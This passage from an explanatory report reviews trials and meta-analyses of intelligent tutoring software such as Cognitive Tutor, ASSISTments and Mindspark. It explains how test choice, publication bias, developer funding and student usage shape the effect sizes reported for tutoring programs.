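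Inexperience is another possible cause, since 11 of the 19 teachers taught the course for only one year. But among the eight who taught it longer, the teaching did not get any closer to what Carnegie Learning intended. In a later article, the team warned that courses of this kind can do more harm than good when teachers implement them poorly, according to co-author Jennifer Steele's summary on her research page, *Competency-Based and Adaptive Instruction*.

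Without a comparison group, probably nobody would have noticed the loss. Most teachers liked the course, and students' attitudes to mathematics did not differ significantly between the groups. The software's records would have shown students completing problems. Even geometry tests in September and June would probably have shown progress, because students learn some geometry in almost any course.

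RAND could detect the loss because other students in the same schools took the usual course during the same months and then sat the same exam. It also helped that the exam did not come from the publisher. A test of what the new curriculum emphasised might have hidden the loss, and PAT's students had their largest advantage on tests of that kind.

### Two small algebra trials

RAND had picked the geometry course partly because, in the words of Ikemoto and colleagues, a randomised trial had shown "significant positive effects" for the algebra course. Steven Ritter of Carnegie Learning and his colleagues ran that trial in 2000–01 in Moore, a suburban district near Oklahoma City. What Works Clearinghouse's *Cognitive Tutor Algebra I* (2009) reports that five schools were to take part, but the researchers excluded one that had too few computers and another that made a scheduling error. In the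 remaining three junior high schools, they randomly assigned six teachers' classes to Cognitive Tutor or the textbook course, so that each teacher taught both.

The trial began with 426 ninth graders. To save money, the researchers gave the algebra exam to only one comparison class per teacher, and the final analysis covered 255 students. Students with the tutor averaged 17.4 points out of 50 and the others averaged 15.3, an effect of 0.38 SD. That is a large gain for a school programme, but it was not statistically significant (p = .09).

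The significant effects were on course grades, which were 0.42 SD higher in the first semester and 0.38 SD higher in the second. The What Works Clearinghouse did not count these grades because the teachers who gave them knew which course each class was taking. Teachers may also have graded different kinds of work in the two courses. Carnegie Learning advised teachers, at least in geometry, to base part of the grade on group work, presentations and work in the computer lab.

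The Oklahoma trial had only 255 students but a lot of influence. In 2009 it was the only one of 14 studies of the algebra course that met the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse (WWC). The WWC treats an effect of at least 0.25 SD as important even if it is not statistically significant, so this trial was enough for it to rate the course "potentially positive".

Cabalo, Jaciw and Vu ran a similar trial on the Hawaiian island of Maui in 2005–06. Nine volunteer teachers from five schools and a community college took part with 22 classes. The researchers paired similar classes where they could and tossed a coin to decide which would use Cognitive Tutor. On the final algebra test, students with the tutor scored 0.18 SD lower than students without it, a difference that again was not significant (p = .23).

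The Maui classes started the course in October or November and added the software in January, so the trial tested a late and partial version of the program. Of the 541 students at the start, 344 had both test scores, according to an Institute of Education Sciences review. The two groups lost similar shares of students (35% with the tutor and 38% without). The tutor group did significantly worse on questions about quadratic equations, by 0.32 SD, but there was almost no difference on problem solving. Quadratics usually come late in an algebra course, so some tutor classes may not have reached them.

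In Virginia Beach, a computer scheduling program assigned students to classes at random, but the researcher analysed only the 445 who completed all three semesters of a slower algebra course. The tutor may have influenced who completed the course, so the Institute of Education Sciences reviewers did not treat the study as a randomised trial. The estimated effect was −0.07 SD. Two-thirds of the teachers using the tutor were replaced in the second year, and the new teachers had no training.

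### The federal study of reading and mathematics software

Congress used the No Child Left Behind Act to order a national study of whether classroom software in general raised achievement. The Department of Education chose 16 products from 160 submissions, as described in *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues, 2007). All 16 had at least some evidence of effectiveness, and 12 had won or been nominated for awards. The products covered reading in first and fourth grade, mathematics in sixth grade, and algebra. Many were practice programs rather than intelligent tutoring systems, but Cognitive Tutor was one of them.

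The study took place in 2004–05 in 132 schools in 33 districts, most of them with many poor students. Within each school, researchers randomly chose which volunteer teachers would use the product. The 439 teachers had about 9,400 students who took tests in both fall and spring. Vendors trained the teachers and provided their usual support, and teachers could stop using a product if they disliked it. The comparison teachers could use any other software they already had.

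None of the four groups of products had a significant effect:

| | With the products | Without |
|---|---|---|
| First-grade reading | 50.2 | 49.5 |
| Fourth-grade reading | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| Sixth-grade mathematics | 52.2 | 50.8 |
| Algebra (per cent correct) | 37.3 | 38.1 |

The first three rows use a scale with a national average of 50 and a standard deviation of about 21, so the largest of these differences, in sixth grade, is only about 0.07 SD. The choice of products should have favoured the software, which makes the result harder to dismiss. Phoebe Cottingham, the federal official in charge, told Education Week (2007) that the result was "a little disappointing". THE Journal's *DOE Software Study* (2007) reported that several education technology groups dismissed the research as flawed or urged caution.

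Teachers' opinions would have given a very different picture. *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues, 2009) reports that between 88% and 92% of teachers, depending on the grade, said they would use the products again. Teachers can see whether a class is busy and whether the program crashes, but not how the class would have scored without the program.

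The study followed 115 of the teachers into a second year with new students, because the first-year result might have reflected teachers' inexperience with the software. The reading effects did not change significantly. The algebra effect improved significantly, but the sixth-grade mathematics effect, already negative in the first year, became significantly worse. Use of the sixth-grade products also fell, from about 14 hours per student to 11, but across the whole study changes in use did not explain changes in effects.

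These 115 teachers were 27% of the original group. In sixth grade, the products' estimated effect was small and positive among all the teachers in the first year but negative among those who stayed. Comparing only the teachers who stayed could give a biased result despite random assignment, because the products may have affected who left. Researchers did not observe classrooms in the second year, so nobody knows whether teachers changed how they used the software.

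The second report, Mathematica's *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products*, also gave separate results for ten products, only one of which had a statistically significant positive effect. Even if none of the ten had worked, there would have been about a 22% chance of at least one such result.

The second-year analysis of Cognitive Tutor covered only 270 students in nine schools. Students who used the software did so for about 31 hours on average and scored 0.23 SD lower than the comparison students, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .30).

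### Homework with ASSISTments

ASSISTments, a free online tool from Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, requires much less of a school than Cognitive Tutor does. Students do their mathematics homework in it, learn immediately whether each answer is right and can ask for hints. Teachers get a report on which problems students found difficult. The school can keep its textbook, so a trial comes closer to measuring the effect of the software alone.

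Roschelle and colleagues (2016), in *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement*, tested ASSISTments in Maine, where the state gave every seventh grader a laptop to take home. They randomly assigned 43 schools with 2,850 students to use ASSISTments or continue their usual homework. On a standardised test at the end of the year, the ASSISTments students scored 0.18 SD higher, a statistically significant gain, and students with low starting scores gained the most. The trial included training for teachers, so some of the gain may have come from better lessons about the homework.

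The research organisation WestEd tried to repeat the Maine trial's positive result in 63 North Carolina schools, 32 of which used ASSISTments in seventh grade. The trial ran from 2018 to 2020, and the state cancelled its spring 2020 tests because of the pandemic. In *Promising Long Term Effects of ASSISTments Online Math Homework Support*, Feng, Huang and Collins (2023) report initial results from a year later, when students from the ASSISTments schools performed better in eighth grade. That is encouraging, because few trials check whether a gain lasts after students stop using the product. But the pandemic disrupted lessons in both groups, so the follow-up isn't a clean repeat of the Maine trial.

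### What "mixed effects" and a null result mean

In 2016 the What Works Clearinghouse combined five studies of Cognitive Tutor's effect on algebra scores and rated the evidence "mixed effects". The average effect was 0.11 SD, or 4 percentile points, and the summary table gives a range from −7 to +19 points. The lower end should be −9, because the same report gives that figure for the Cognitive Tutor part of the federal study. An earlier review gave that result as −6, so the reviewers probably updated the figure but not the range.

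The upper end, +19, comes from PAT's first evaluation in Pittsburgh, which was not randomised. The average gives every study equal weight, so the 247 students in Pittsburgh count as much as the 11,066 in RAND's high school trial. Without Pittsburgh, the four randomised trials average only 0.01 SD by the same method. Weighting all five studies by their number of students gives 0.08 SD.

"Mixed effects" might suggest that the course worked in some places and failed in others. The three smaller randomised trials can't show that. Their estimates are far apart, but these rough intervals, calculated from the published p-values, overlap:

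| Trial | Assigned by chance | Students | Effect | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | Classes | 255 | 0.38 SD | −0.06 to 0.82 |
| Maui | Classes | 344 | −0.18 SD | −0.47 to 0.11 |
| Federal study, Cognitive Tutor only | Teachers | 270 | −0.23 SD | −0.67 to 0.21 |

All three results are null and compatible with a true effect of 0.08 SD. Chance alone could explain much of the difference between them.

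The null result from Maui is fairly good evidence against a large benefit from this late and shortened version of the course. A true gain of 0.38 SD, the estimate from Oklahoma, would fit the Maui data very poorly, and so would a gain of 0.20 SD. But the trial can't rule out a gain of 0.10 SD, the median in Kraft's collection of education trials, or a serious loss. The interval extends down to −0.47 SD, a loss nearly twice the size of the gain students ordinarily make between ninth and tenth grade.

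To show that a product makes practically no difference, researchers need a confidence interval that contains only trivial effects. If trivial means between −0.05 and 0.05 SD, the standard error can be at most about 0.025, even if the estimate is exactly zero. RAND's trial had 73 high schools and a standard error of about 0.10. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of schools, a trial with the same design would need roughly 1,100 schools.

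## Why reported effect sizes differ so much

The average effect in the four randomised trials of Cognitive Tutor in algebra is almost zero, yet some reviews of intelligent tutoring systems report typical gains of 0.6 SD or more. Part of this gap comes from real differences between products and classrooms, but much of it comes from how researchers measured the effect. Measurement choices could just as easily produce such a gap in studies of AI tutors.

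### Bloom's two standard deviations

The highest figure in the field comes from human tutoring. In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that students with a personal tutor scored 2 SD higher than students in an ordinary class, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 98th. He called the search for an affordable way to match this the "two-sigma problem", after the symbol for the standard deviation.

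Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, trace the claim that tutoring raises scores by 2 standard deviations (SD) to two studies by Bloom's graduate students. Each study compared an ordinary class with two mastery learning groups, one of which also had undergraduate tutors. Mastery learning without tutors raised scores by 1.2 SD, and the tutors added 0.8 SD. More than half of the 2 SD gain therefore came from the mastery materials and procedures, and neither study tested tutoring on its own.

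Later estimates are much lower. Kulik and Fletcher found a median effect of 0.40 SD across five reviews of human tutoring. *The effects of a university-led high impact tutoring program*, a report on a trial in seven Oklahoma high schools, cites Matthew Kraft and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 282 randomised trials. The average effect was 0.42 SD, but only 0.16 SD in programmes with 1,000 students or more.

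### Five reviews, five averages

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 meta-analysis tested the common belief that tutoring works better the more often the tutor interacts with the student (summarised in a later talk, VanLehn 2012). Answer-based software responds only to the final answer. Step-based software, such as PAT, responds to each step, and substep-based software also asks about the reasoning behind a step.

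If the belief were right, the effects should have risen from answer-based to step-based to substep-based software, with human tutors at the top. University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* gives VanLehn's averages as 0.31 SD for answer-based software, 0.76 for step-based software and 0.79 for human tutors. But substep-based software averaged only 0.40, so it appeared to work less well than the simpler step-based software.

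Kulik and Fletcher found a simpler explanation in the comparison groups. Many of the substep studies gave these students reading material taken from the tutor itself, which is much harder to outperform than an ordinary lesson. When the comparison was ordinary teaching, substep-based systems had an average effect of 0.63 SD and step-based systems 0.60.

The other reviews covered different subjects and students. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, 2013) covered only school mathematics. *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes* (Ma, Adesope and colleagues, 2014) included all subjects and ages, as did Kulik and Fletcher's review, whose studies range from third-grade subtraction to military training. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students* (Leite, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covered US schools.

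| Review | What it combined | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| VanLehn's 2011 review | 54 comparisons with untutored students, from 28 studies | 0.58 SD |
| Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper | 26 reports on school mathematics | 0.01 to 0.09 SD |
| Ma and colleagues | 107 comparisons, all ages and subjects | 0.41 SD |
| Kulik and Fletcher | 50 studies, all ages and subjects | 0.66 SD (median) |
| Leite and colleagues | 18 studies in US schools | 0.27 SD |

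The reviewers also weighted their studies differently. Kulik and Fletcher counted every study equally, whether it had 24 students or 9,840. Fixed-effect weighting, which assumes that every study estimates the same true effect, would have given the largest study nearly 750 times the weight of the smallest. Random-effects weighting allows the true effect to vary between studies and would have reduced that ratio to about five. With random-effects weights and a slightly different effect-size formula, their average was 0.50 SD.

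### Who wrote the test

Kulik and Fletcher found that effect sizes differed most by type of test. The average effect was 0.73 SD in the 38 studies that used tests written by researchers or teachers, and 0.13 SD in the nine that used standardised tests, which come from a state, a district or a test publisher. The gap was similar in PAT's first evaluation, where the effect was 0.99 SD on tests written to suit the new curriculum and 0.36 SD on standardised tests.

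Kulik and Fletcher defend the tests that researchers write, arguing that a multiple-choice exam may barely measure the problem solving that a tutor is designed to teach. They also excluded studies whose tests reused questions from the lessons. But students who have never practised a certain kind of problem will do badly on a test full of such problems, however well their teacher has taught everything else. A large effect on such a test may show only that the two groups studied different things.

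Test type also accounts for much of the disagreement between the most and least favourable reviews. In school mathematics, Kulik and Fletcher found an average of 0.72 SD in studies that used tests written by researchers or teachers, and 0.10 SD in studies that used only standardised tests. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found 0.03 SD for standardised tests in the same subject, only 0.07 SD below Kulik and Fletcher's figure for those tests.

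The review by Ma and colleagues is the exception, with random-effects averages of 0.41 SD on researchers' tests and 0.42 SD on standardised ones. With fixed-effect weights, which favour large studies, the average for standardised tests drops to 0.27 SD, while the one for researchers' tests hardly changes. The larger studies with standardised tests must therefore have found smaller effects. The review also stopped too early to include RAND's algebra trial, which had about 25,000 students, compared with 14,321 participants in the whole review.

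An average that mixes both types of test is hard to interpret. *The effectiveness of intelligent tutoring systems on K‐12 students' reading comprehension* reports an average effect of 0.60 SD from 19 studies with a mixture of tests. A district that judges its schools by a state reading test can't tell from that figure what effect to expect on the state test.

### How the same gain becomes 0.25, 0.40 or 0.80 SD

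Suppose a tutor teaches students to read linear graphs. At the end of the year, they take an algebra exam with 40 questions, ten of them about graphs. On average, they answer two more graph questions correctly than the comparison students and do equally well on the rest. If the standard deviation of the total scores is 8 points, the effect size is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25 SD.

Now suppose the researchers use only the ten graph questions. Scores on a ten-question test can't spread as widely, so the standard deviation might be 2.5 points. The effect size is then 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.80 SD. The students have learned as much as before, but the researchers have dropped the thirty questions on which the tutor made no difference.

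The choice of students can have a similar effect. Suppose the researchers use the full exam but run the trial only in remedial classes, where students' scores are more alike and the standard deviation is 5 points. The same two extra answers now give 2 ÷ 5, or 0.40 SD.

Readers can correct for this if the researchers report the gain in points and the standard deviation they used. Dividing the remedial students' gain by the standard deviation for all students brings the effect back to 0.25 SD. The effect size also depends slightly on whether researchers use the comparison group's standard deviation or one pooled from both groups. In the 36 studies where Kulik and Fletcher could calculate both, the pooled standard deviation gave a median effect 0.08 SD lower.

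### What the comparison students were doing

Tutoring systems show the largest effects when the comparison students have had no teaching on the topic. Ma and colleagues found an average effect of 1.23 SD in the few studies of this kind, compared with 0.44 SD against ordinary classes and 0.36 SD against textbooks or workbooks. Against individual human tutors, the average effect was −0.11 SD, which was not statistically significant.

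*A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of intelligent tutoring systems on college students' academic learning* (Cooper and Steenbergen-Hu, 2014) combined 39 studies in higher education. Kulik and Fletcher report that the effect was 0.86 SD against no teaching, 0.37 SD against conventional teaching and −0.25 SD against human tutors. The comparisons come from different studies, so the products and tests varied too. But the order is the same in both reviews, as one would expect.

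The Oklahoma trial of human tutoring used a demanding comparison. All of the students were ninth graders who were behind in mathematics, and all took an extra mathematics class on top of their normal algebra course. They were randomly assigned either to spend three periods a week of the extra class with a tutor, in groups of two or three, or to have only a classroom teacher. *The effects of a university-led high impact tutoring program* reports that the tutored students finished 0.13 SD ahead. If the comparison students had taken an art class instead of the extra mathematics, the difference would probably have been larger, but researchers could not have separated the effect of the tutors from the effect of the extra mathematics.

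The same problem arises when one group of students uses an AI tutor for an extra half hour a day and the other group gets no extra instruction. The trial would measure the combined effect of the tutor and the extra time. A district may well want to know that, but the trial wouldn't show whether the tutor helps more than a half hour of worksheets would.

### Small trials and missing trials

Kulik and Fletcher found an average effect of 0.78 SD in studies with up to 80 participants, 0.53 SD in those with 81 to 250, and 0.30 SD in larger ones. Two evaluations of a US Navy tutor produced the largest effects in their collection, 1.97 SD with 40 participants and 3.18 SD with 24.

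This pattern has some innocent explanations. For example, a developer can personally train three teachers but not three hundred. Small studies also tend to be short and to use the researchers' own tests, which makes the effect of study size hard to isolate. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found an average effect of 0.26 SD when students used the software for less than a school year and −0.01 SD when they used it for a year or longer. Short studies may find larger effects because the software is still new to students, or because students are tested before they have had time to forget.

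Another reason is publication bias: researchers and journals are more likely to publish positive results than null or negative ones. This distorts small trials the most. If researchers randomly assign 80 students individually, the standard error is about 0.22 SD, so an estimated effect has to reach about 0.44 SD to be statistically significant. Suppose the true effect is 0.10 SD and only significant gains are published. The published estimates would then average about 0.54 SD, more than five times the true effect, even if every researcher had worked honestly and well.

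The evidence for publication bias in this field is suggestive but not conclusive. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found an average of 0.30 SD in journal articles and −0.01 SD in theses, government reports and other sources. When they used only effects adjusted for earlier scores and similar differences, the gap was no longer significant. They also used trim and fill, a method that checks for an imbalance between high and low results and adds estimates for studies that seem to be missing. This reduced their highest average from 0.09 to 0.03 SD. That average was already small before the correction because they had searched for unpublished work.

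The same patterns appear beyond tutoring software. In *How Methodological Features Affect Effect Sizes in Education* (2016), Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin examined 645 studies of preschool, reading, mathematics and science programmes. Effects were roughly twice as large in published studies as in unpublished ones, in small studies as in large ones, and on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones. These features often occur together, so halving an effect once for each would overcorrect. Still, a small published study that uses its experimenters' own test is likely to be a poor guide to the effect a district will see on its state exam.

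Large independent trials tend to show smaller effects. In *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs Are Often Uninformative* (2019), Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis analysed 141 trials commissioned by official bodies in England and the United States, with more than 1.2 million students in total. The average effect was 0.06 SD, and the average confidence interval was 0.30 SD wide. An interval of that width centred on 0.06 runs from −0.09 to 0.21 SD, which includes both a small loss and an effect that would count as large on Kraft's scale. For this reason, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis called many of the results uninformative.

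Adrian Simpson reasonably objected in *Whose Prior Is It Anyway?* (2019) that this verdict depends on what one expected beforehand. Someone who expected a gain of 0.5 SD learns a lot from an interval of −0.09 to 0.21, but someone trying to decide between 0 and 0.10 learns very little. Most claims for AI tutors are closer to the first case, so even an imprecise trial could refute the boldest of them. Simpson's objection doesn't affect the average of 0.06 SD.

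### Who ran the study, and who counted it

Developers' own studies tend to produce larger effects. Kulik and Fletcher list 15 studies of Cognitive Tutor and earlier tutors from the same group. The eight written by researchers from that group or from Carnegie Learning average 0.64 SD, while the seven by other people average 0.12 SD. The developers more often used their own tests, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because on standardised tests alone their four studies average 0.27 SD and the other researchers' six average 0.02 SD.

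Ten studies are too few to settle the matter, and the developers' four include PAT's non-randomised evaluation. But a broader analysis of studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations* (2020) by Rebecca Wolf and colleagues, also found substantially larger effects when developers had carried out or commissioned the evaluation. It found evidence that this was not simply because those products were better.

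Developers can report larger effects than independent evaluators without cheating. They know which schools will use the product well and which skills it teaches best, and they can leave a disappointing pilot unpublished. An independent evaluator with a public grant usually has to report the result whatever it is, as RAND did when it found a loss in geometry.

Effect sizes also depend on which results reviewers include. Kulik and Fletcher excluded results from classrooms where the software had been badly implemented. For RAND's algebra trial, they used the second-year effect of 0.20 SD and left out the first-year effect of −0.06 SD, reasoning that teachers were still new to the course. Including it would hardly have changed their overall average, but the rule is risky because people look harder for faults in implementation when a result disappoints them. First-year results are also relevant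 to districts that buy the product, since their teachers will be new to it at first.

Different reviews can report different effect sizes for the same study. The What Works Clearinghouse put the Maui trial at −0.18 SD. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper list it at −0.22 SD before adjustment for students' starting scores and 0.03 SD after it. They also describe a study of Cognitive Tutor in which students finished 0.22 SD ahead on one test but only 0.02 SD ahead on the state test. Kulik and Fletcher list that study at 0.22 SD.

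### Mindspark, from 314 students to 40 schools

Most of these comparisons are between different products, but two trials by overlapping research teams tested the same one, Mindspark. This Indian program teaches mathematics and Hindi at each student's own level. In the first trial, 314 students got access to it at special centres outside school, on top of their normal lessons. After four and a half months, the students with access were 0.37 SD ahead in mathematics and 0.23 SD ahead in Hindi.

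In *Adapting for scale*, Muralidharan and Singh (2025) then tested Mindspark in government schools in Rajasthan. They paired 80 schools and gave one school in each pair, chosen at random, access to the program, which reached about 6,500 students in grades 1 to 8. After 18 months, these students were 0.22 SD ahead in mathematics and 0.20 SD ahead in Hindi. The fairest comparison with the first trial is after four to five months, when the gain in mathematics was 0.15 SD, less than half the original 0.37 SD.

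The researchers used independent tests in both trials, so a switch from the developer's test to a neutral one can't explain the drop. Several other things changed at once. Students in the first trial had volunteered, while schools in the second enrolled whole classes. In the second trial, some students also had to share a computer, and ordinary teachers supervised the sessions. Perhaps most importantly, Mindspark added to students' lessons in the first trial but replaced between a quarter and half of the weekly lessons in each subject in the second, so the first result was partly an effect of extra teaching.

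The school version had a smaller effect size than the centres, but Muralidharan and Singh calculate that it produced about twice as much learning per dollar. Students in the comparison schools gained 0.47 SD in mathematics over the same 18 months, so the program increased learning by almost half.

The Rajasthan trial also shows that an official exam is not always the better test. Mindspark had no significant effect in either subject on the schools' own exams in grades 5 and 8. The average eighth grader was working at about a fourth-grade level in mathematics, and more than 97% of the mathematics questions that Mindspark set for eighth graders were below their grade. The researchers' tests included easier questions from outside sources, none of them from Mindspark, so they could detect progress that the exams missed. The trial needed both kinds of test, because parents care about exam results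 even when the exams miss some of what children have learned.

### What a claim about an AI tutor should include

If a company says its AI tutor raises mathematics scores by 0.4 standard deviations, a district can't yet compare that figure with RAND's result or a rival's. It needs to know who wrote the test, whether students took it without AI, what the comparison students were doing, and how many students and schools took part. It also needs to know the gain in points, the standard deviation used to calculate the effect size, who paid for the trial, and who ran it.

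This fits in a paragraph. For an imaginary product, it might read:

> We randomly assigned 30 of 60 middle schools to use the tutor. In May, students in those schools scored 4 points higher on the state mathematics test, which they took without AI (95% interval: −3 to 11 points). The statewide standard deviation is 50 points, so the effect is 0.08 SD. The result counts all students in the assigned schools, including the third who rarely logged in. Both groups had the same amount of mathematics teaching, and about half of the comparison students used a chatbot for homework. The company paid for the trial, but a university ran it and published the choice of test and the analysis plan before the trial began. This was the only trial of the product.

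The last sentence of the example matters because without it, a company with five trials could describe only the best one. If the company also found an effect of 0.4 SD on its own test, it can report that next to the 0.08, with some sample questions so that teachers can judge whether the comparison students had a chance to learn the material.

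## How classroom use changes the measured effect

The logs from RAND's algebra trial don't fit the simple idea that more use of tutoring software means more learning. When a trial finds a small average effect, a company can reply that many students hardly used its product and that those who used it learned more. Researchers can look into such a reply because tutoring software logs what each student did.

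### Less software, larger effect

*Mastery Learning in Practice* analyses the logs of 4,460 students in 18 high schools that switched to Cognitive Tutor. In these schools, at least 80% of the students appeared in the logs in both years. The course is made up of units, such as ratios and proportions, and each unit has several sections. The typical student did much less on the software in the second year, when the course raised high school scores, than in the first, when it did not:

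| Median per student | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on the software | 33.5 | 23.8 |
| Problems | 309 | 228 |
| Sections | 43 | 36.5 |
| Units | 9 | 10 |

Students probably used the software for far less time than planned in both years. If a school year has 180 lessons of 45 minutes, the planned two days in five come to 54 hours. Some records were probably missing, so students may have used it somewhat more than the table shows. Use fell in the second year in Texas, Kentucky and New Jersey, but rose in Michigan, Louisiana and Connecticut.

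Schools also followed the publisher's course less closely in the second year. Some, mostly in Texas, Kentucky and Michigan, asked for customised versions that reordered the topics, usually to fit state standards or test dates. Texas schools switched to these versions almost entirely. As a result, many more students worked on some units. The unit on equations with variables on both sides is seventeenth in the standard order, but in the second year more students worked on it than on any of the six units before it.

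Students mastered a slightly smaller share of the sections they worked on, 81% instead of 85%. Most of the other sections ended when the student ran out of problems and the software moved them on without mastery. Teachers could also move a student on by hand, and the share of sections that ended this way rose from about 1% to 2%. The changes were much larger in Texas, where the share ended by teachers rose from 3% to 14% and the share mastered fell from 84% to 59%.

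Teachers seem to have moved students for several reasons. In about 40% of cases, at least three-quarters of the class had already finished the section, so the teacher was probably helping a slower student catch up. In Texas, teachers often moved many students on the same day, and in Michigan they took almost everyone out of certain sections. In the second year, differences between schools accounted for 43% of the variation and differences between students for only 1%, which suggests that school policy mattered more than individual students' needs.

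### What could explain the second year

The extra ten hours of software use in the first year may well have helped students while something else held them back, so we can't conclude that students learn more with less software.

Teachers' own experience did not seem to matter in the second year, but schools as a whole may have got better at running the course. Teachers rarely moved students by hand before January of the first year, and did so most often in the last months of the second. They may have been learning to use the software's controls, although upcoming state tests could also explain the pattern.

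The customised versions might have helped by matching the software to the topics teachers were covering in class. If so, the improvement should have been largest in schools that used them and small in Connecticut, where every teacher kept the standard course. But schools chose whether to customise, so even that pattern would not prove that customising caused the improvement. It would also be hard to detect, because 73 high schools were barely enough to measure the average effect.

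Moving students on before mastery is a less likely explanation. When the researchers compared classmates with similar pretest scores and backgrounds, students whom a teacher had moved on early at least once scored 0.15 SD lower on the final test (95% interval: −0.21 to −0.09). An unmeasured difference as important as the pretest could account for almost all of this gap. But across the whole sample, rather than within classes, students whom teachers moved on early more often tended to gain more between the two tests.

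Chance may also explain part of the change, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The two yearly estimates for high schools, −0.10 and 0.22 SD, are 0.32 SD apart, and each has a standard error of about 0.10. If the errors in the two years are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.10² + 0.10²), or 0.14, which gives a p-value of about .02. The question-by-question analysis by Sales and colleagues gave a p-value below .001, but that is probably too small because the analysis did not allow for a whole school having an unusually good or bad year.

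### Why heavy users score higher

Comparing students within the same year doesn't solve the problem, because students and teachers decide how much to use the software. Imagine 100 students with a program that teaches them nothing. Half are motivated and score 60 on average, and the other half average 40. Forty of the motivated students use the program heavily, but only ten of the others do.

The 50 heavy users then average (40 × 60 + 10 × 40) ÷ 50 = 56 points, and the 50 light users average (10 × 60 + 40 × 40) ÷ 50 = 44 points. If the standard deviation is 20 points, heavy users are 0.6 SD ahead, even though the program has no effect. A randomised trial avoids this error by comparing all 100 students given the program, who average 50 points, with 100 similar students without it, who would also average 50.

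Comparing heavy users of a tutor with light users introduces selection bias, because the students who choose to use it heavily would have scored higher anyway. Adjusting for earlier scores doesn't remove all of the bias, since two students with the same score in September may differ a lot in how hard they will work by March. The bias can also run the other way. If teachers give extra time on the software to students who are falling behind, a program that helps them may look useless or even harmful.

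A well-known example comes from the Coronary Drug Project, a US trial of heart drugs. It reported in 1980 that about 15% of the men who took most of their placebo pills died within five years, compared with about 28% of those who took fewer. The pills contained no drug, so the men who took them regularly must have differed in other ways.

### The 5 percent problem

*The 5 Percent Problem* (Holt, 2024) found that only about 5% of students in studies of popular online mathematics programs used them as recommended. The studies reported good results for these students. *The solution for the 'other 95 percent' to learn math* (Horn, 2024) lists effects of 0.26 SD for Khan Academy, 0.22 for i-Ready, 0.20 for DreamBox and 0.14 for IXL. According to Education Next's *The Practice Problem*, the Khan Academy study covered 99 school districts, and 4.7% of the students reached the recommended 30 minutes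 a week.

If Khan Academy caused the whole gain of 0.26 SD and the other students gained nothing, the average gain across all students would be 0.047 × 0.26, or about 0.01 SD. The other students may have gained something from shorter sessions, so the true average could be higher. But 0.26 SD could overstate Khan Academy's effect, since Holt notes that the 5% tend to come from richer families and to do better in school already.

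Holt argues that schools should make sure the students who need these programs most get the recommended amount. But we can't infer from the 5% how much the other 95% would gain, because students who practise at a teacher's insistence may work differently from those who chose to log in.

### From assignment to participation

The treatment-on-the-treated effect avoids comparing keen students with reluctant ones. To calculate it, researchers work out what share of each group used the product, subtract one share from the other, and divide the intent-to-treat effect by the difference:

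treatment-on-the-treated effect = intent-to-treat effect ÷ (share using the product if assigned − share using it in the comparison group)

Suppose the intent-to-treat effect is 0.06 SD, and 70% of the assigned students but only 10% of the comparison students used the tutor. Assignment therefore changed whether 60% of students used it. If the whole effect came from those students, they gained 0.06 ÷ 0.60, or 0.10 SD, on average. The confidence interval widens by about the same factor, so this calculation can't make a nonsignificant result significant.

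The formula assumes that assignment is random and noticeably raises participation. It also assumes that no student does the opposite of what they are assigned to do, such as using the tutor only if placed in the comparison group. Most importantly, it assumes that assignment affects scores only through participation. Even if these assumptions hold, the result doesn't cover students who would have used the tutor anyway or those who would never log in.

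RAND's algebra trial shows how the most important assumption, that assignment to the tutor affects only students who use it, can fail. In 43 high schools with usable records, *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* found logs for 88% of the second-year students assigned to the tutor. About 3% of comparison students also had logs, presumably because they had changed schools, according to Sales and Pane. If having a log counts as participation, dividing the effect of 0.22 SD by the difference in participation, 0.85, gives about 0.26 SD. However, students who never opened the software still got the new textbook and a newly trained teacher, so they may have contributed to the 0.22. Some students without logs may also have used the software but had their records lost.

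The definition of participation matters just as much. If the intent-to-treat effect is 0.05 SD and only the 5% of students who reach the recommended weekly time count as participants, dividing the effect by that share gives 1.0 SD. This is implausibly high because the calculation attributes the whole gain to those students, including any gain among students who practised for 20 minutes a week when the recommendation was 30. Participation should therefore include any use that could affect scores.

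### Comparing students by the use they would have made

The treatment-on-the-treated estimate doesn't show whether the effect differs between heavy and light users. Principal stratification, which the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced in 2002, can address that question. It groups all students, including those in the control group, by how much they would use the product if they were assigned to it.

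Each student has two possible test scores, Y(1) if assigned to the tutor and Y(0) if not, and two possible amounts of use, U(1) and U(0). A principal stratum is a group of students with the same pair of values for U(1) and U(0). The comparison students in RAND's trial had almost no access to Cognitive Tutor, so U(0) was zero and only U(1) mattered. The effect for students who would use the tutor by an amount u is

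τ(u) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | U(1) = u]

where E means the average and the vertical bar means "among students for whom". The amount a student would use the tutor if assigned to it doesn't depend on the actual assignment, so random assignment balances it between the groups, just as it balances age.

Nobody can observe U(1) for comparison students. In the example of the useless program, comparison students who would have been heavy users average 56 points and the others average 44, but researchers see only the overall average of 50. They would see the same average if both groups scored 50, in which case the program would have raised heavy users' scores by six points and lowered light users' scores by six. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to predict which comparison students would have used the program heavily.

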